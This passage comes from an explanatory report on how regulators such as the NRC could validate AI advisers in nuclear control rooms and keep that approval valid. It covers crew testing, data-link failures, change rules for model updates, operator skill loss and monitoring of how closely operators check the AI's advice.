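To test how crews handle a mistaken AI, testers should introduce the fault that misleads it and let the AI produce its own advice. In the earlier example, they would make the simulated level sensor drift. The wrong diagnosis, its high confidence and its plausible explanation would then appear together, as they would in the plant. If testers typed a wrong recommendation onto the screen instead, the other displays might contradict it and make the task too easy.

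The developers would first have to search for faults that the AI gets wrong, which can uncover failures that nobody would have thought to script. If they find no such faults, the testers can still replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one, but they should then change the AI's explanation to match.

The applicant also needs a comparison with crews who have no AI adviser. Suppose seven of eight crews without the adviser find the drifting sensor in time, but only three of eight with it do. Even this large difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06 in a one-sided exact test). A reviewer should still treat it as a serious problem, because the burden of proof is on the applicant to show that the design is safe.

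The evidence from elsewhere is indirect, because none of the experiments on automation failure described earlier tested a reactor crew with a learned adviser.

#### A failing or false data link

The NRC's sample of conditions already includes broken data lines and the loss of displays or controls, so a reviewer has grounds to ask for communication failures. An off-site centre would need several kinds:

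| Problem | What the operators see | What the test should measure |
|---|---|---|
| Readings arrive 40 seconds late | The plant seems slow to respond | Whether operators repeat commands that have already worked |
| The link fails | Old values that may look current | Time until the crew notices and starts its plan for a lost link |
| Data arrive but commands do not | A reactor that ignores instructions | Time until the crew uses another way to shut it down |
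| An intruder replays old data | A normal plant | Whether the crew checks by an independent route after a security warning |

Simulator tests that use replayed data need a different standard for success, because no crew can detect a perfect recording by looking at it. The applicant should set a limit on how long the crew may take to obtain a reading from outside the suspect system, or to put the reactor in a safe state without one.

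The demonstration between California and New Mexico provides no evidence on any of these problems except an accidental delay, because nobody interrupted its link.

#### Both ends of the link

In an ordinary validation, a tester can play the colleague outside the control room by reading from a script. At a remotely operated plant, that colleague may be the only person who can see the equipment. The scripted technician arrives on time, goes to the right cabinet and describes exactly what the operators need to know, whereas a real technician may be stuck behind a locked gate or looking at the wrong reactor.

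The applicant should therefore test the two groups together, with operators at the centre and technicians who make the actual journey. In the earlier lost-link example, travel time made the shutdown late, but a simulator test with a scripted technician could easily have ended in a pass. The joint test should also include an unplanned transfer of control.

#### Testing in stages

An applicant can test all this throughout the design, starting with paper exercises and simple simulators and ending with full crews. If it waits for the final validation, it will find problems when they are most expensive to fix. The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, has worked on this approach, which it calls multistage validation.

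Early stages do not need a complete control room, so they can involve many more people. A developer could show the AI's advice to 60 operators on a desktop simulator and measure how often they accept a wrong diagnosis. The developer could then use the few full-scope sessions to see whether a crew working together corrects the mistake.

NuScale's tests show what validating in stages can add. After the integrated validation, NuScale changed the interface and procedures in response to the discrepancies and the operators' comments, so the three-operator crews tested an improved design. Before their own test, those crews ran the scenarios from 2016. With half as many people as the earlier crews, they finished every timed task within the limit and had the same average awareness score, 93%. This comparison is more informative than either result alone, although NuScale had not strictly protected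 the old scenarios and could not be certain that nobody had seen them. The NRC thought it unlikely that anyone had.

An applicant cannot simply add together results from different stages. If the same eight crews take part in four tests, the sample is still eight crews, and they know the design better each time. The people in NuScale's three-operator test had all taken part in the integrated validation, although NRC guidance advises against using participants from earlier evaluations. A developer with few trained operators may have to reuse them, but it should keep at least some away from the early tests so that the final one includes people who have never seen the AI make a mistake.

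## Does approval still hold after the system or its operators change?

Crews who pass a validation have shown that they can work with one version of a system soon after training. The plant may then run for decades, while its software changes many times and its operators forget some skills and pick up new habits. To keep its approval meaningful, the NRC requires the plant's owner to monitor how well people perform and to ask permission before making certain changes. These requirements work better for deliberate changes than for ones nobody notices.

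### Human performance monitoring

The last element of NUREG-0711 is meant to keep the validation's conclusions true over time. The NRC expects the owner to show that crews can still complete important actions within their time limits. After a modification, the owner should also check that crews perform as well as it assumed when justifying the change. If performance declines, the owner should find the cause and determine whether the problem is isolated or could affect other crews.

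A newly modified control room needs extra attention because habits that suited the old equipment can cause errors on the new, a problem called "negative transfer". The NRC also warns that when a plant makes many small modifications, operators may get too little training on each. An AI system that its vendor updates every month would be an extreme case of both problems.

Supervision is hard to monitor because it often involves no action that can be timed. The plant's records look the same whether an operator checks the AI's advice before agreeing with it or agrees without checking.

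### Which changes need approval?

US reactor owners make many changes without asking the NRC. The test for these is Section 50.59, *Changes, tests, and experiments* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The owner compares the proposed change with the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the analyses that show it is safe. It needs a licence amendment if the change affects the plant's technical specifications or meets any of eight criteria. The change would meet one if it did any of the following:

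- more than minimally increased the frequency of an accident, or the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions;
- more than minimally increased the consequences of either;
- created the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a new result;
- exceeded or altered a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material;
- departed from the method of evaluation used in the safety analysis.

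The criteria do not mention operators, but the definition of procedures includes the operator actions and response times assumed in the safety analysis report. The owner would therefore have to evaluate a change that left an operator six minutes for an action assumed to take ten. However, the assumed response times might not reveal that a change had made operators less careful about checking advice.

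The owner does the evaluation itself, keeps a written record and sends the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The NRC might therefore not learn of an AI update until nearly two years after operators began using it, unless an inspector found it sooner.

For digital equipment, the NRC endorses extra guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, with some additions. A 2020 version on the NRC website covers new failure modes, functions that move from several devices into one, and software faults that disable several systems at once. Comments on a 2016 draft, also published by the NRC, criticized it for covering the physical interface but having no section on cognitive errors. The comments do not show whether the final guidance has the same gap, but an owner evaluating an AI update should consider those errors either way.

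The rule for nuclear fuel facilities is broader. It explicitly covers changes to computer programs and to the activities of personnel, according to CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal regulations. A reactor owner could reasonably use the same list when deciding which changes to evaluate.

### When a change affects human actions

If a change does reach the NRC, its reviewers can use NUREG-1764, *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* (2007). It covers new actions, changes in how people perform existing ones, and changes in what a task demands, such as less time to complete it.

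Reviewers first estimate how much risk the whole change adds and rate the human action by the importance measures described earlier. They then adjust the result for factors the calculation leaves out. A high-risk action gets a review that uses most elements of NUREG-0711, and a medium-risk action gets a shorter one. For a low-risk action, reviewers usually just confirm the rating.

For high-risk actions, the guide calls for validation with more than one crew, even if the interface stays the same. This would suit an AI update well. But the guide does not cover equipment changes that do not affect human actions, and reviewers use it only for changes that owners submit. An owner who believes an update leaves the operators' work unchanged may never submit it. Park and colleagues add that advanced reactors have little equivalent guidance.

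### Changes under Part 53

The Part 53 test depends more directly on risk. Section 53.1550, as given in CustomsMobile's *Evaluating changes to facility as described in Final Safety Analysis Reports*, requires an owner to get approval for a change that would make a sequence of events newly significant for risk, push the plant's overall risk past its limit or more than minimally weaken defence in depth. Other triggers include a new design-basis accident. The definitions in the eCFR's *Updating licensing-basis information and determining the need for NRC approval* again include assumed operator actions and response times.

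At a self-reliant plant, the accident analysis does not rely on operators to mitigate events, so a decline in their performance may not change its results. The analysis for the invented microreactor does not rely on the AI system either, so if the company replaced the model that controls load following, the defence-in-depth criterion might be the only one relevant to the change.

Another part of the rule offers a better way to control such updates. The eCFR's *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information* bars an owner from reducing the effectiveness of its emergency plan without approval, and similarly protects security plans. It has no matching paragraph for human performance. However, changes to anything described in a programme document must conform to the requirements of any programme document the NRC has approved. A reviewer could therefore ask the applicant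 to put its rules for AI updates into one of these documents before the plant is licensed.

The NRC has also proposed changes to Section 50.59. Its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) would let owners use risk assessment results to show that a plant change makes accidents and malfunctions only minimally more likely. The risk model would have to cover the change fully, which for an AI adviser should include the chance that operators accept wrong advice. Comments were due by 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman expected the Commission to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

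### How AI changes behind the same screen

An AI system's behaviour can change even when its display looks exactly as it did during validation.

| What changes | Example | Does the change rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers retrain the model on last year's plant records | Yes, if the change affects a function described in the safety analysis report |
| Model | The vendor installs a new version for all its customers | On the same terms, but the owner has to know about it |
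| Data | A technician recalibrates a flow meter | Possibly, but it may look like routine maintenance |
| Plant conditions | A pump wears, or cooling water warms in summer | Probably not, because nobody has modified anything |

Only monitoring can catch a problem in the last row. The owner would have to keep comparing the system's answers with the cause engineers later find for each fault.

A deliberate update can also cause trouble, even if it makes the system better on average. Suppose the developers of the feedwater adviser trained version 1 on simulated faults, including many during start-up. They then retrain it on a year of plant records, almost all from steady operation. Each version makes 1,000 recommendations, 950 at steady power and 50 during start-up.

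With version 1, operators saw occasional mistakes at steady power but none during start-up. They learned to check four in five recommendations at steady power and only one in five during start-up. For simplicity, we assume that checking a mistaken recommendation always exposes the mistake.

| Result | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at steady power | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong during start-up | 0 | 15 |
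| Overall accuracy | 94% | 96.5% |
| Wrong recommendations that operators catch | 48 | 19 |
| Wrong recommendations that operators miss | 12 | 16 |
| Missed during start-up | 0 | 12 |

The update reduces the adviser's mistakes from 60 to 35, yet operators miss a third more of them. They still check most where version 1 was most often wrong, which was sensible before the update. The new version is most often wrong elsewhere, and nothing on the screen shows this.

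Separate results for start-up would show that the update did not make malfunctions less likely in that phase and that operators now have a more demanding task, one of the effects that NUREG-1764 covers. An owner who looked only at overall accuracy could conclude instead that the update made malfunctions less likely and needed no approval.

### Which evidence is still valid?

The owner does not have to discard the whole original review. If the update changes only the model, much of the evidence still applies.

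| Original evidence | After the update |
|---|---|
| Display meets interface guidelines | Still valid if the display and its messages are the same |
| Time available before the plant reaches a limit | Still valid, because the plant behaves as before |
| Time needed to start the pump by hand | Valid for the physical steps, but not for recognising the need |
| Accuracy and calibration of the adviser | Invalid until the developers repeat the tests for each condition |
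| Crews' ability to catch wrong advice | Invalid for start-up, where version 1 made no mistakes to catch |
| Probability that the adviser and operator both fail | Needs a new estimate |
| Training on the adviser's weaknesses | Out of date |

A small test can therefore replace a full validation. Several crews could use version 2 to start up the simulated plant and face the faults that version 2 now gets wrong. If version 2 also explained its advice differently, the owner would have to reconsider the display.

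### Operators lose some skills faster than others

Even if the software doesn't change, the people who validated the design may become less able to take over. The best evidence comes from aviation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures.

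Hand-flying skills can also fade. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach and found that recent practice predicted their performance better than total experience did. The two studies set different tasks, so they do not directly contradict each other. For a reactor, the losses in diagnosis and planning are more worrying, because an operator can usually start a pump with one command but must work out which pump to start and why.

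A medical study suggests that diagnostic skill could decline within months of introducing AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI that points out possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload could explain some or all of the drop.

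Nobody appears to have published a similar before-and-after measurement for reactor crews. Their regular simulator training may protect them better than doctors' ordinary work does, but only if some sessions require them to diagnose faults without the AI. Otherwise, operators will get no practice at managing without it.

### When the vendor understands the system and the owner is responsible

A company that runs many identical reactors may leave updates and training to the vendor. This helps because the vendor knows the system best and can learn from every plant, but it can separate the people who understand the automation from those who must answer for its mistakes. In the start-up example, the vendor's engineers might know that version 2 had been exposed to few start-ups, while the operators' training still described version 1 as reliable during start-up.

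To avoid a gap in responsibility like the one at Marshall, the owner needs someone on staff who can test a new version, see its errors for each operating condition, and refuse to install it. The vendor's contract should require notice of every update, including those the vendor considers minor.

Updating the whole fleet at once also gives every reactor the same weakness. If all six hypothetical microreactors get version 2 on the same day, its lower reliability during start-up affects all of them. The owner could install it at one reactor first, but the two operators would then have to remember which reactor has which version. It would be safer to run the new version in the background, hidden from operators, while engineers compare its answers with the old version's. This would show how the AI's errors had changed, but not how operators would respond to them.

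### Could medical device rules be a model?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that reads scans and monitors patients, and it faces the same problem of frequent updates. Under a predetermined change control plan, it can approve certain future changes along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts:

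- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing the update;
- an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

If the manufacturer follows the plan and the update passes its tests, the manufacturer does not need to submit that change again. If the update fails the tests or goes beyond the plan, the ordinary rules apply and may require a new submission. The manufacturer cannot use the plan to give the device a new intended use.

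The NRC has proposed a similar rule for computer models used in safety analyses. It would approve an owner's process for showing that a model is credible, and the owner could then change its methods without a separate review each time. The NRC cites other FDA guidance, on assessing the credibility of models, as a precedent. The proposal covers methods of analysis, not advice to operators, so it would not authorise updates to the feedwater adviser.

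A change plan lets a device manufacturer skip reviews it would otherwise need, but a reactor owner may not need approval to update an adviser in the first place, so a plan could add restrictions. Owners would have little reason to adopt one unless the NRC required it before they could rely on the adviser in their safety case.

A plan for the adviser could allow retraining on its four known faults, provided that accuracy does not fall in any operating condition. Version 2 would not meet this requirement because its accuracy falls during start-up. Adding a new type of fault, using a new source of data or moving from giving advice to controlling equipment would trigger a review.

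The plan would also need enough test cases from rare conditions. Even with no errors in 50 independent start-up cases, the upper bound on the error rate is about 5.8%, by the same formula as for validation crews.

FDA plans focus on the device's performance, so a nuclear version would also need to cover operators. The owner should compare where the old and new versions make mistakes, test crews on the conditions where the new version does worse, and train operators before they use the update. It should also limit how often it updates the system, because operators cannot learn a system's weaknesses if they change every month. If the owner restores the old version, it needs to tell operators that the old weaknesses are back.

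### Warning signs in service

Plants can track several signs of weakening supervision, but all of them can mislead.

| Sign | What it may reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Operators override the AI less often | They may have stopped checking it | The AI may have improved |
| Operators miss deliberately wrong advice in simulator sessions | They trust the AI too much | They may check more carefully because they expect a test |
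| Operators take longer to notice faults | Their attention or diagnostic skill is declining | Faults that nobody notices do not enter the average |
| Operators open independent readings less often | They rely on the AI's summary | Opening a display does not prove that they thought about it |
| Crews perform worse in sessions without the AI | They are losing skills | They may practise only the faults that usually appear in the sessions |
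| The AI receives unfamiliar combinations of readings | Plant conditions have moved away from its training data | Some unfamiliar readings are harmless, and errors can also occur on familiar ones |

The override rate can be badly misleading on its own. In the start-up example, operators miss more mistakes after the update, even though the override rate falls from 4.8% (48 of 1,000 recommendations) with version 1 to 1.9% (19 of 1,000) with version 2. A manager could easily take the lower rate as proof that the update worked. To detect the increase in missed mistakes, engineers would have to investigate a sample of the recommendations that operators accepted, including many from start-up.

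Giving operators deliberately wrong advice tests more directly whether they catch the AI's errors, but plants should do this only in a simulator, where it cannot harm the reactor. Each operator will usually face only a few wrong recommendations. Someone who misses one in five still has an 11% chance of catching all ten in a test, so a perfect score is weak evidence of one person's reliability. Results from many crews would be stronger evidence, as long as the plant keeps them separate for each version of the AI and each operating condition.

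The owner should decide in advance which results will lead to action. It might investigate if crews fail to catch more than two of 20 wrong recommendations, and withdraw the adviser from start-up if the results confirm a problem. Without such a limit, each bad result can seem too small to matter, as the repeated console failures did before the Predator crash.
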